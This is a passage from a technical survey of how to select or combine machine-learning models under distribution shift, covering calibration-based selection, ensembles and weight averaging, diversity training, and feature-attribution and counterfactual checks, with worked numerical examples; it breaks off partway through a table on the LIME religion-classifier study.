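| Dataset | Best validation accuracy | Lowest ECE, no accuracy filter | Lowest negative log-likelihood, no filter | Filter, then both measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 60.9% | 2.6% | 60.4% | 61.1% |
| PACS | 80.7% | 73.6% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Terra Incognita | 42.7% | 41.4% | 42.8% | 43.0% |

The OfficeHome result shows why the accuracy threshold is necessary. In 94.4% of those runs, the checkpoint with the lowest ECE was the one saved before any training. An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes, so its low confidence matches its low accuracy. Negative log-likelihood avoids this problem because it also penalizes a model for giving the true label little probability.

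With the filter, selecting by calibration made little difference to accuracy. Liu and colleagues developed the rule on PACS. On the other two datasets, it raised mean target accuracy by 0.21 points (95% interval −0.06 to 0.50) and improved target calibration slightly. Of all 540 runs, 14% lost at least one point of target accuracy.

Validation accuracy also predicted target accuracy poorly among these closely matched models. Within the half-point band, the average rank correlation between the two was −0.05 on OfficeHome, 0.14 on PACS and 0.07 on Terra Incognita. Using calibration to break ties therefore discards little useful information.

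Temperature scaling is a simpler way to get much of the calibration gain. It divides a network's raw scores by one constant, fitted on validation data, and never changes the predicted class. After this step, checkpoints chosen by the new rule and by validation accuracy had almost the same ECE on the target. In another comparison, limited to two algorithms and two datasets, checkpoints chosen by accuracy on left-out training domains were better calibrated on the target than those chosen by calibration on familiar domains, with no clear difference in accuracy.

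These experiments only weakly test the original claim about spurious features. Checkpoints from one run may all rely on nearly the same features. Liu and colleagues also did not recalibrate the checkpoints before ranking them, so the rule could reject one for harmless overconfidence. A fairer test would use a varied pool of models on data with a known spurious feature that is less artificial than digit colour.

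*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) compared calibration with many other scores on corrupted and perturbed CIFAR-10 images. Measures of sharpness, meaning how quickly the loss rises when the weights change, and of sensitivity to the input were among the best individual selectors, though differences between families of measures were small and varied with the architecture. The study is only loosely relevant to calibration across domains because all the source data came from one domain. It also measured calibration on training examples that the networks in the main comparison fitted almost perfectly, so expected calibration error (ECE) could vary little. It counted a smaller gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images as better, so a model that scores 60% and 58% would beat one that scores 99% and 80%.

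### Calibration gaps with other causes

A model's calibration can differ between hospitals even if the model uses no unstable feature. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* when covariate shift, in which only the inputs change, leaves calibration unaffected. Among inputs to which the model assigns the same probability, the average true probability of the label must stay the same.

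Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.8 for every patient in a group at one hospital. Half are young, with a risk of 0.9, and half are old, with a risk of 0.7, so the model is calibrated there. At another hospital, where 80% of such patients are old, their average risk is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74, so the model overestimates it by 0.06. The error arises because the model doesn't account for age, even though the disease is the same and the model may use only sound medical evidence. Its output would still be spurious under Wald and colleagues' definition, because the label depends on the hospital even after accounting for the output.

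A change in how common the disease is can have the same effect. If a test flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, 90% of its alarms are correct when half the patients are ill, but only 50% are correct when a tenth are ill. The rule would then penalize a model whose evidence is equally reliable at both hospitals. Comparing class frequencies across the training domains is a simple check for this.

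Wald and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the domain affects the label only through the features. This assumption also excludes changes in the labelling rule, such as a stricter definition of the disease at the target hospital. Perfect calibration at every earlier hospital does not protect against such changes.

### Good calibration on familiar data may not last

Calibration within a single domain is a much weaker sign than calibration across several. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues evaluated the uncertainty estimates of neural networks under dataset shift, and Liu and colleagues cite that work for the finding that calibration can deteriorate. More recent measurements show how large the loss can be. Dong and colleagues trained networks to be calibrated on their source data and then measured ECE on the target:

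| Source → target | ECE on source | ECE on target |
|---|---|---|
| Two digit collections → MNIST | 0.015 | 0.162 |
| Art, cartoons and sketches → photographs (PACS) | 0.038 | 0.223 |
| ImageNet photographs → sketches | 0.015 | 0.558 |

The first two networks learned from several domains, but a network can be well calibrated on the combined data and still be poorly calibrated in some of those domains. Its probabilities can also be either too high or too low. *RoboJev* (2026) describes a model that judges from images whether a robot has completed its task. Its ECE rose from 0.032 on a familiar robot to 0.148 in unseen domains, where it often gave successful attempts too low a probability.

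Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts. On five of the tasks, better calibration under shift tended to come with worse in-distribution (ID) calibration. For instance, adding a few unrelated texture images to the calibration data improved calibration on shifted data but sometimes made it substantially worse on ID data. In such cases, selecting the version with the lowest ID calibration error would select the one with worse calibration under shift. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated on both kinds of data, and averaging several models also helped.

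Some methods that use a model's predictions on the target can still work when calibration there is poor. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu and colleagues found that agreement between models ranked candidates slightly better on RxRx1, a set of cell images, than on ImageNet-R (0.979 against 0.926), even though calibration was much worse on RxRx1.

### Measuring ECE on limited data

ECE depends on how predictions are binned. Suppose a model assigns 0.92 confidence to its predictions on one group of images and is right on 97% of them, and assigns 0.98 on an equally large group and is right on 93%. In a single bin from 0.9 to 1, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 95%, so the errors cancel and the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.05.

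Narrower bins contain fewer examples, so chance can create gaps between confidence and accuracy even when a model is well calibrated. For a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are all close to 75%, measured on 1,000 images, the ECE would average about 0.011 with one bin and about 0.035 with the images divided evenly among ten narrow bins. The second figure is not far below the colour model's true value of 0.05. Because the rule needs a separate estimate in every domain, chance errors in small domains can easily determine which model is selected. Selectors should use the same bins and similar sample sizes for all candidates, and check whether the choice changes when they resample the data.

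Roschewitz and colleagues also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the labels. It needs no bins, but it depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so replacing ECE with it would change what the rule measures. On the pooled digit data, the colour model's score for the probability of label 1 would be 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.13 and the shape model's 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19. Lower is better, so selecting by Brier score would pick the colour model.

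### Multicalibration

A model can be calibrated at every hospital and still be wrong about groups within each one. Multicalibration, a condition from research on fairness, requires calibration within many groups at once, and the groups may overlap. For every function h in a chosen family, the model must satisfy

E[(Y − f(X)) × h(X) | f(X)] = 0

If h is always 1, this is ordinary calibration. If h is 1 for old patients and 0 for everyone else, it is calibration among old patients. The model above that predicted 0.8 for both age groups fails this test. One that predicted 0.9 for the young and 0.7 for the old would pass, and would stay calibrated for any mix of ages. The function h can also be an importance weight. If the family includes the correct weight for a target under covariate shift, a multicalibrated model remains calibrated on that target.

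Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, let h depend on the label as well as the input, so that the condition can cover concept shift. For each training domain e they use the weight

h(x, y) = p_e(x, y) / p_S(x, y)

where p_S is the distribution of the pooled data. This weight turns the pooled data into the data of domain e. They prove that multicalibration for all these weights is equivalent to invariance across the domains, which extends the lemma of Wald and colleagues to models that are only approximately calibrated. If the average squared calibration gap, weighted in this way, is at most α for every domain, then no remapping of the model's outputs can lower its mean squared error in any domain by more than 2√α. For the colour model, α is 0.05² = 0.0025, which gives a limit of 0.1. The true improvement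 from remapping is only 0.0025, so the guarantee is loose here.

A larger family of functions protects against more shifts, but fewer models satisfy it. In the extreme case h(x, y) = y, a model would have to predict every label exactly, which is impossible when labels are noisy.

Wu and colleagues also built a training procedure, MC-PseudoLabel, that adjusts an existing model until it is approximately multicalibrated. They tested it on regression tasks and chose hyperparameters both with and without target labels. The table shows results for two tasks, predicting personal income in unfamiliar occupations and estimating poverty from satellite images of unfamiliar countries.

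| Method | Income error, in-domain validation | Income error, oracle selection | Poverty correlation, in-domain validation | Poverty correlation, oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.487 | 0.452 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| CLOvE | 0.455 | 0.450 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MC-PseudoLabel | 0.428 | 0.411 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

CLOvE has a penalty strength that someone must choose. When this was done without target labels, its performance fell from 0.51 to 0.46 on the poverty task and barely fell on the income task. The paper describes the poverty result as sharply degraded, but the drop is smaller than the uncertainty of 0.09 reported for the 0.46.

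On a third task, predicting a ship's power consumption, ID and OOD errors were strongly correlated across MC-PseudoLabel models with different hyperparameters and seeds, but not across ERM models. Training for multicalibration may therefore make in-domain validation more reliable, at least in this case. The experiments did not include classification or use multicalibration error to choose among finished models.

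## Averaging models instead of choosing one

When a selection rule picks a single model, errors in its ranking directly affect performance on the target distribution. An ensemble depends less on picking the right model because it combines several of the candidates already available for selection, usually by averaging their predictions.

### How averaging reduces error

Suppose several models each predict a number y. Write f_i for the prediction of model i and f̄ for the average prediction. Each model's error has two parts:

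f_i − y = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the models gives

mean of (f_i − y)² = mean of (f_i − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − y) × mean of (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − y)²

The deviations from the average sum to zero, so the middle term disappears. Rearranging the rest gives

(f̄ − y)² = mean of (f_i − y)² − mean of (f_i − f̄)²

The ensemble's squared error is therefore the members' mean squared error minus their spread. The table shows this calculation for two sets of three predictions when the true value is 10.

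| Predictions | Average | Members' mean squared error | Spread | Ensemble's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 12, 15 | 11 | (16 + 4 + 25) / 3 = 15 | (25 + 1 + 16) / 3 = 14 | 1 |
| 12, 12, 15 | 13 | (4 + 4 + 25) / 3 = 11 | (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2 | 9 |

In the first row, the ensemble beats its best member, whose squared error is 4. In the second row, the first model's prediction has improved from 6 to 12, but the ensemble gets worse because all three models now err in the same direction. Choosing the best model would be better than averaging in this case.

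The identity is algebraic, so it holds for every input, including those from a shifted target distribution. It guarantees only that the ensemble does at least as well as its members do on average, which is the expected result of choosing one at random.

Accuracy has no such guarantee. If three classifiers make independent errors and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time on a two-class task, the vote is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than any single classifier.

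### Averaging predictions or weights

Averaging predictions requires running every network on every input, so using five networks takes about five times as much computation as using one. Averaging weights produces a single network that takes no more computation to run than any of the originals, but the originals must all have the same architecture, and the averaged network can be useless.

A tiny network that multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b computes 2x with weights (1, 2) and also with weights (−1, −2). Averaging the two networks' predictions gives 2x, but averaging their weights gives (0, 0), a network that always outputs zero. If the two networks instead have similar weights, such as (1, 2) and (1.2, 1.8), the average prediction is 2.08x, and the network with the average weights, (1.1, 1.9), computes 2.09x.

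A Taylor expansion around the average weights θ̄ explains the difference:

mean of f(θ_i) ≈ f(θ̄) + ½ × mean of (θ_i − θ̄)ᵀ H (θ_i − θ̄)

H contains the second derivatives of the network's output. The first-order term vanishes for the same reason as before. Weight averaging therefore approximates prediction averaging when the remaining term is small, which happens when the networks are close together in a region where the output has little curvature. In the second example, this term is −0.01x.

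Checkpoints from one training run often meet this condition, and models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network can too. *Model soups* (2022) reports that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models often gave a better model than the usual method of keeping the one with the best validation score. The condition is less likely to hold for networks that have learned different rules. The BERT runs that relied on word overlap and those that used syntax lay in separate low-error regions, so a network halfway between them might not apply either rule well.

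### Averaging along a training run

*SWAD* (2021) builds on stochastic weight averaging, which continues training a network at a high or cyclical learning rate, saves its weights at regular intervals and averages them. The aim is to find a flat minimum, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, on the theory that such solutions also do better in unfamiliar domains. SWAD uses the validation loss to decide when to start and stop averaging. This adds three hyperparameters and requires more frequent validation.

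Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, found that a simpler procedure works about as well for pretrained networks:

1. Train for 100 steps without averaging.
2. From then on, update a running average of the weights after every step.
3. Measure the validation accuracy of the averaged network at intervals, and keep the version with the best score.

With n sets of weights in the average so far, including the current one, the update is

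new average = old average + (current weights − old average) / n

They also built an "ensemble of averages" by averaging the raw scores of the averaged networks from six independent runs. The table shows mean target accuracy over five DomainBed datasets for three pretrained networks.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-50, 1 billion images | RegNetY-16GF, 3.6 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, average single run | 64.0% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
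| Ensemble of six ordinary runs | 66.8% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| SWAD | 66.9% | – | 73.2% |
| Running average, average single run | 66.5% | 71.6% | 75.6% |
| Ensemble of averages | 68.0% | 72.7% | 76.6% |

Averaging within one run gained 2.5 to 5 points over ERM, roughly as much as an ensemble of six ordinary runs, with a sixth of the compute at inference. Combining six averaged runs added another 1.0 to 1.5 points. The gains grew with the amount of pretraining. Running averages also raised ordinary test accuracy, from 94.4% to 96.8% on PACS and from 77.1% to 83.6% on OfficeHome, so the gains are not specific to distribution shift.

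Arpit and colleagues explain the improvement with a version of the squared-error identity for classification loss. The expected loss of a single run equals the loss of an ideal ensemble of all possible runs plus a variance term, which measures how far single runs differ from that ensemble. To test whether a running average behaves like an ensemble, they calculated the second-order term of the Taylor expansion on 1,000 images from an unfamiliar camera and found that it was close to zero compared with the networks' raw scores. But a running average of thousands of checkpoints does no better than combining six separate runs with the smallest network. They take this as a sign that checkpoints from one run differ less in what they compute than separate runs do.

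### A steadier guide within a run

Running averages also help with choosing a checkpoint. During ordinary training, target accuracy can fluctuate sharply while validation accuracy barely changes, so the checkpoint with the best validation score may have poor target accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation between validation and target accuracy within a run, for the four camera locations in Terra Incognita.

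| Target camera | Ordinary network | Averaged network |
|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| L38 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| L43 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| L46 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Across all five datasets, averaging raised this correlation for 19 of 22 targets. The exceptions were two targets in VLCS and the photographs in PACS, where it fell from 0.09 to −0.38. A high correlation can also arise because both accuracies rise smoothly throughout training. On DomainNet, averaging raised the correlation to 1 for every target, so keeping the last checkpoint would probably have worked as well as choosing one by validation score.

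Arpit and colleagues compared separately trained networks at the same point in training and found that validation accuracy was an unreliable guide to target accuracy, with or without running averages. Putting all the runs into an ensemble avoids having to choose between them.

### Combining a standard and a robust model

The candidate models often include a standard model that is better on familiar data and a robust one that is better on shifted data. For example, a fine-tuned CLIP model scored 81.7% on ImageNet and 52.4% on artistic renditions of the same classes, while CLIP without fine-tuning scored 68.4% and 77.5%. Choosing between them requires guessing how many inputs will be unfamiliar.

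Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) use both models in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*. They rescale each model's scores so that its average confidence on in-distribution validation data equals its accuracy there, then average the two models' probabilities. The method needs no target data.

Without calibration, an overconfident model can dominate the average. Suppose the standard model gives label A a probability of 0.99, and the robust model gives label B a probability of 0.70. The average probability of A is (0.99 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.645, so the ensemble predicts A. If calibration lowers the standard model's 0.99 to 0.65, the average is 0.475 and the ensemble predicts B.

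The table shows average results on 11 natural shifts, such as new regions in satellite images, new species of familiar animals and new drawing styles.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The ensemble matched or beat both of its members on 10 of the 11 targets. Kumar and colleagues also tried using ID validation accuracy to choose how much weight to give each model. Over a wider set of 14 shifts, that version averaged 72.1% accuracy on the target, compared with 74.7% for the calibrated ensemble and 74.6% for the robust model alone. Tuning the weights this way has the same weakness as choosing a model by ID validation, because it favors whichever model does better on ID data.

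On the three additional shifts, in which a spurious feature reverses, the ensemble's accuracy fell between those of its members. The reported averages imply about 75% for the ensemble, 61% for the standard model and 83% for the robust one. Someone who expected a reversal would have done better to use the robust model alone.

Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern. They assume that the two models' outputs are independent given the label. If both models are also calibrated on ID data and the classes are equally common, adding their raw scores is the best way to combine them on ID data. On the target, the ensemble does at least as well as either model if the spurious feature is missing, or if both models' evidence weakens to the same degree. If the spurious feature reverses, the ensemble can be no better than the robust model.

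The digit example meets the independence assumption. After calibration, the colour model is 85% confident and the shape model 75%. When they disagree, the colour model's label gets an average probability of (0.85 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.55, so the ensemble predicts the colour model's label on every image. It therefore scores the same as the colour model, 85% on the training domains and 10% on the target.

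If the target images were grey and the colour model gave each label a probability of 0.5, the ensemble would predict from shape and score 75%. But if the colours were random and as vivid as before, the colour model would remain 85% confident, and the ensemble would score 50%. A feature therefore counts as "missing" in the theory only if its absence makes the standard model uncertain. Kumar and colleagues found that this does not always happen in practice, since the standard model could be more confident than the robust one on shifted data but less accurate.

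### EnsV: using the ensemble to choose one model

Sometimes a team has to deploy a single model, perhaps because an ensemble would be too slow. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use an ensemble to choose it. Their method, EnsV, needs only the candidates' predictions on unlabelled target data:

1. For each target input, average the probabilities that all the candidates give to each class.
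2. Take the class with the highest average as a stand-in label.
3. Measure how often each candidate agrees with the stand-in labels, and pick the one that agrees most.

The EnsV paper describes its method as certified to avoid the worst candidate, but its proof only compares the ensemble with the worst candidate on log loss (negative log-likelihood). Because −log is convex, the loss of an average probability is never more than the average of the losses, which cannot exceed the worst candidate's loss. If the candidates give different probabilities to the true label, the ensemble is strictly better than the worst one.

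The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the ensemble's accuracy, and the ensemble can be less accurate than every member, as in the voting example. The proof also doesn't cover the third step, in which EnsV picks a candidate by its agreement with the ensemble, or bound the selection regret.

All three gaps matter in the digit example. Suppose the candidates are one shape model and two almost identical colour models, with the same confidences as before. On the target, the ensemble's log loss is about 1.12, well below the colour models' 1.72, so the guarantee holds. But the two colour models outweigh the shape model whenever they disagree with it, so the stand-in labels follow colour and are right on only about 10% of images. EnsV therefore picks a colour model, with a regret of about 65 points.

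The experimental results are much better than this. Hu and colleagues tested EnsV on choosing hyperparameters for domain adaptation algorithms, usually from seven candidates. The table covers tasks in which the source and target have the same classes. Its last column gives the selected models' average target accuracy on OfficeHome, where the worst candidates averaged 60.3% and the best 70.7%.

| Method | Times it chose the worst candidate | Accuracy on OfficeHome |
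|---|---|---|
| Source validation accuracy | 16 of 110 | 66.3% |
| Average entropy | 15 of 131 | 68.6% |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 33 of 131 | 66.0% |
| Reverse validation | 2 of 110 | 69.7% |
| EnsV | 0 of 131 | 70.4% |

Choosing at random from seven candidates would pick the worst one about 16 times in 110, so source validation was no better than chance at avoiding it. Reverse validation, the strongest alternative, labels the target data with an adapted model, adapts back to the source domain and checks the result against the source labels. Unlike EnsV, it requires extra training. EnsV also avoided the worst candidate on all 41 tasks in which some source classes were missing from the target or the source data were unavailable.

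These are good results for pools in which most candidates are reasonable. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that EnsV can fail when most candidates are poor, when the pool has only one good model and one poor one, or when the candidates barely differ. In one test, they started with the best of 28 candidates and added progressively worse ones, and EnsV's choice stayed above the median.

A few target labels can correct the consensus when most candidate models are wrong. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) start from the candidates' combined predictions, as EnsV does, and use them to estimate how often each model confuses each pair of classes. Their method, CODA, then selects the most informative examples to label one at a time, as MODEL SELECTOR does, and updates the estimates after each label. On more than half of 26 tasks, it found a model within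 1 point of the best with fewer than 25 labels. On 18 of the tasks, it had lower cumulative regret over the first 100 labels than five other labelling strategies, including MODEL SELECTOR.

CODA did worse than labelling examples at random on several tasks, most clearly on two with uneven classes. On CivilComments, the best model was right on 98% of the common class and only 54% of the rare one. CODA initially overestimated how common the rare class was and so undervalued that model. On CoLA, a language task, CODA again overestimated how balanced the classes were, but it overrated a biased model and chose one that always predicted the same class.

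### ZooD: ranking and combining pretrained models

With dozens of pretrained networks to choose from, fine-tuning every one can be too expensive. Dong, Muhammad and colleagues (2022), in *ZooD*, rank them without fine-tuning. For each network, they hold out one training domain at a time, fit a simple linear model to the network's features on the other domains, and calculate

score = log p(held-out labels | held-out features, other domains) + log p(held-out features | other domains' features)

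The first term is high if the linear model predicts the labels in the held-out domain well, and the second is high if the features there look like those in the other domains. ZooD ranks the networks by their average score over the held-out domains. It then joins the features of the top three, discards uninformative features, and trains one classifier on the rest. The classifier learns how much weight to give each feature, so ZooD combines the networks' features rather than averaging their predictions or weights.

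Dong, Muhammad and colleagues tested 35 pretrained networks. The table gives target accuracy on three datasets and the average over five.

| Method | PACS | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked network | 96.0% | 37.3% | 48.2% | 69.1% |
| Top three, all features | 95.5% | 38.2% | 50.5% | 69.9% |
| Top three, selected features | 96.3% | 42.3% | 50.6% | 71.0% |

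Combining networks in ZooD gained 1.9 points on average, and more than half of that came from discarding features. Most of ZooD's lead over earlier methods therefore comes from choosing a strong pretrained network. On Terra Incognita, all three versions of ZooD scored below the 46.1% that ERM achieves by fine-tuning a whole ResNet-50. The ranking was also least reliable there, with a weighted rank correlation of 0.46, against 0.76 to 0.92 on the other datasets.

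Scoring all 35 networks on seven datasets took 13 GPU hours, compared with 35,140 for fine-tuning them. Like other leave-one-domain-out methods, ZooD cannot detect a feature that reverses only on the target.

### Shared errors

Averaging removes only the errors on which the members differ. Arpit and colleagues describe this as reducing the variance while leaving the loss of the ideal ensemble unchanged. On Terra Incognita, their ResNet-50 ensemble of averages reached 52.3% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for ERM, but still misclassified nearly half the images.

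Suppose every candidate in the digit example uses colour but misreads it on 1% of images, independently of the others. Each one scores 84.3% on the training domains and 10.8% on the target. A vote among many of them almost never misreads a colour, so it scores 85% on the training domains and 10% on the target. Averaging has made the colour classifier more reliable, but validation accuracy would reflect only the gain on the training domains and not the slight loss on the target.

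In a mixed pool, the result depends on how many models of each kind there are. If calibrated colour models have 85% confidence and shape models have 75%, the average follows shape only when shape models outnumber colour models by more than 1.4 to 1. An ensemble of 8 colour models and 12 shape models scores 75% on the target, while one with 9 and 11 scores 10%. Choosing which models to include is therefore still a form of model selection. Rerunning one training pipeline may not produce enough shape models, since training can favour colour, the spurious feature.

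### Training models to disagree

A pool that lacks a good model can be widened by training models to differ. Teney and colleagues' diversity penalty did this by pushing networks to respond to different features of the training images. Two methods from 2023, DivDis and D-BAT, instead push models to give different answers on unlabelled images while still fitting the labelled training data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, compared them. For two models, both methods minimize

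classification loss of both models + α × agreement on unlabelled data

The unlabelled data matter because the training images may not distinguish between the candidate rules. If every training image of a 0 also contained a car, and every training image of a 1 also contained a truck, a digit classifier and a vehicle classifier would fit equally well. Only images that pair a 0 with a truck or a 1 with a car can distinguish between the two rules.

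D-BAT first trains an ordinary model and then a second one that tries to contradict it. For a two-class task, its agreement term for each image is

−log[P₁(0) × P₂(1) + P₁(1) × P₂(0)]

where P₁(0) is the first model's probability for class 0, and so on. The bracket is the probability that the models give different labels if each draws its label at random from its own probabilities. DivDis trains the models together and minimizes the mutual information between their predictions, so that knowing one model's answer says nothing about the other's. A second penalty keeps each model's mix of predicted classes close to a chosen mix, usually that of the training data.

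The two methods therefore suit different unlabelled data. D-BAT works best when the spurious feature always indicates the wrong label in that data, because a model that uses the true feature then disagrees with the first model on every image. DivDis works best when the spurious feature indicates the right label half the time, because the two features are then unrelated. Benoit and colleagues proved this for a simple two-dimensional task and found the same pattern on images that combine digits with cars or trucks. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the unlabelled data differed from the best mix for the method.

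In the digit example, shape and colour disagree on 70% of target images. D-BAT would push for disagreement on all target images, and DivDis on about half, so neither objective exactly matches the shape model. Practitioners usually cannot measure how often the spurious feature is right on unlabelled data, so it is hard to know which method to use.

The results also depend on the network. On OfficeHome and a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always match in training, the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best. Benoit and colleagues then built a two-class task from CIFAR-10 with two misleading rules, one that a fully connected network tends to learn and one that a ResNet-18 tends to learn. They kept the labelled data fixed and changed only the unlabelled images given to D-BAT.

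| Rule that always gives the wrong label on the unlabelled data | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one the fully connected network tends to learn | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one ResNet-18 tends to learn | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Each network did well only when the unlabelled images contradicted its own shortcut. An architecture that works on one dataset may therefore do little better than chance on another.

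Training more models did not help. On Waterbirds, D-BAT's best model had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% with either two models or five, and DivDis's best model stayed between 48% and 52%. The models also need some tendency to learn useful features, because disagreement alone does not guarantee a good model. Benoit and colleagues prove that, with 1,000 target images and two classes, 1,999 models could each disagree with every other on at least half the images and all do no better than random guessing.

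In all these experiments, Benoit and colleagues report the accuracy of the best model in each set, which they assume an oracle picks. In practice, someone must choose the model. Averaging the models is a poor alternative, because when two equally confident models contradict each other, their average favours neither label. DivDis chooses a model using a few labelled target examples or human judgement. A few labels are enough because the models disagree so often, as the shape and colour models do.

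## Checking which features a model uses

Someone who can see which features each candidate model uses may be able to choose between them without target labels. They would reject a model whose explanations show that it relies on features that should not matter, even if it has the best validation score. In the digit example, they would reject the colour model because the task is to read digits. They can also use knowledge that is not in the data, such as the fact that a hospital's name does not affect how a child's bones grow. This approach assumes that the explanation describes the model correctly, that a person will recognize the bad feature in it, and that relying on this feature will reduce accuracy on the target.

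### Feature attribution

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its contribution to a prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that works with any classifier:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed or greyed out.
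3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class of interest.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which parts are present. Copies close to the original count more, and only a few parts may have a weight.
5. Show those parts and their weights.

Suppose a classifier sorts messages into atheism and Christianity, and one message contains the words "Posting" and "God". The classifier gives atheism a probability of 0.88 with both words present, 0.92 with only "Posting", 0.18 with only "God" and 0.30 with neither. A linear model fitted to these four versions of the message, weighted equally, gives "Posting" a weight of +0.66 and "God" a weight of −0.08. The prediction therefore depends mostly on "Posting", which comes from the message header.

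For images, researchers often use gradients instead, which measure how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Shading the image by these values gives a saliency map. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds them up along a path from a baseline image b, often plain black, to the real image x:

attribution of pixel i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b)) / ∂x_i dt

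Because of the first factor, a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the model depends on that pixel being black.

An attribution map shows which parts of an image a model relies on, but it may not show which property of those parts matters. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. Greying out patches cannot explain this prediction, because the tone covers the whole image. The digits have the same problem, since the colour fills exactly the pixels that make up the shape. Maps for a model that uses colour and a model that uses shape would both highlight the digit's strokes. Separate gradients for the red and green channels would differ between the two models, but the usual map merges the channels into one value per pixel.

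### Concept tests

A concept test asks about a property instead of a location. The best-known method is TCAV, which Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe and test. It works as follows:

1. Collect images that have the concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and others that do not.
2. Record the outputs of one of the network's layers for both sets, and train a linear classifier to separate them. Its weights form a direction v in the space of those outputs.
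3. For each image of a class, calculate how the class score changes when the layer's output h moves slightly along v:

sensitivity = ∇_h(class score) · v

4. Report the share of images for which the sensitivity is positive.

Adebayo and colleagues trained the linear classifier 100 times for each concept and tested the results for statistical significance, to avoid picking out a concept by chance.

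The method can test whether a model uses colour in the digit example, where a pixel map fails. However, the direction v may track something that merely accompanies the concept. In the pooled training data, 67.5% of red images show a digit from 5 to 9, compared with 32.5% of green images. A direction that followed shape alone would therefore separate red from green images with 67.5% accuracy, and the shape model would appear to depend on redness. A closer association makes the mistake harder to notice. If 95% of tagged X-rays came from one type of scanner and 95% of untagged ones from another, a direction that tracked the scanner would identify tags with 95% accuracy, so a high score for the linear classifier cannot rule out the mistake. The remedy is to choose concept images in which the two properties vary independently, such as equal numbers of red and green versions of every digit.

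### Counterfactual edits

A more direct check is to change the suspected feature, leave everything else alone and see whether the prediction changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this to establish which of their models really relied on a planted signal. Their spurious score for a signal c linked to class j is

score = P(model predicts j after c is added | model did not predict j before)

A model counted as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its scores were below 0.1 for every class and every signal tested.

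Labelled validation data also make it possible to measure each candidate's accuracy on the edited images. Swapping red and green in every pooled training image keeps the labels valid because the shape doesn't change. Colour then matches the label on 15% of images instead of 85%. The table shows the results for the two idealized models.

| Check | Colour model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a merged pixel map that falls on the digit | 100% | 100% |
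| Predictions that change when the digit is recoloured | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy on recoloured validation images | 15% | 75% |
| True accuracy on the target | 10% | 75% |

If we select by accuracy on the recoloured images, we choose the shape model. Worst-group validation leads to the same choice but requires enough real examples in which colour and label disagree. Recolouring creates such examples, so it would work even if colour had matched the label on every training image.

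Edits can also show that a model relies partly on a feature. The third candidate in the calibration section always follows colour, but it is less confident when shape disagrees. Recolouring a red 7 lowers the probability it gives label 1 from 0.94 to 0.35, which changes its answer. Replacing the 7 with a red 2 lowers that probability only to 0.65, so the answer stays the same.

Recolouring a digit changes only its colour, but few edits are this precise. Painting over a chest tube in an X-ray also alters the lung behind it and may leave visible edges, so the prediction could change because of this damage rather than the tube's absence. If an edit removes real signs of disease, the original label no longer applies. Edits also test only features that someone already suspects the model of using.

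We also cannot tell from a changed prediction whether relying on the feature will do harm. If colour matched the label on 90% of target images, as it does in training domain A, the colour model would still fail the recolouring test, but rejecting it would lower accuracy by 15 points.

### The LIME selection study

Ribeiro and colleagues tested explanations on a real selection problem. They trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell atheist from Christian messages in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. They trained a second one on the same data after removing many features that would not generalize. To measure accuracy outside 20 Newsgroups, they collected 819 atheist and 819 Christian web pages.

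| Classifier | Newsgroup test set | Religion web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original data | 94.0% | 57.3% |
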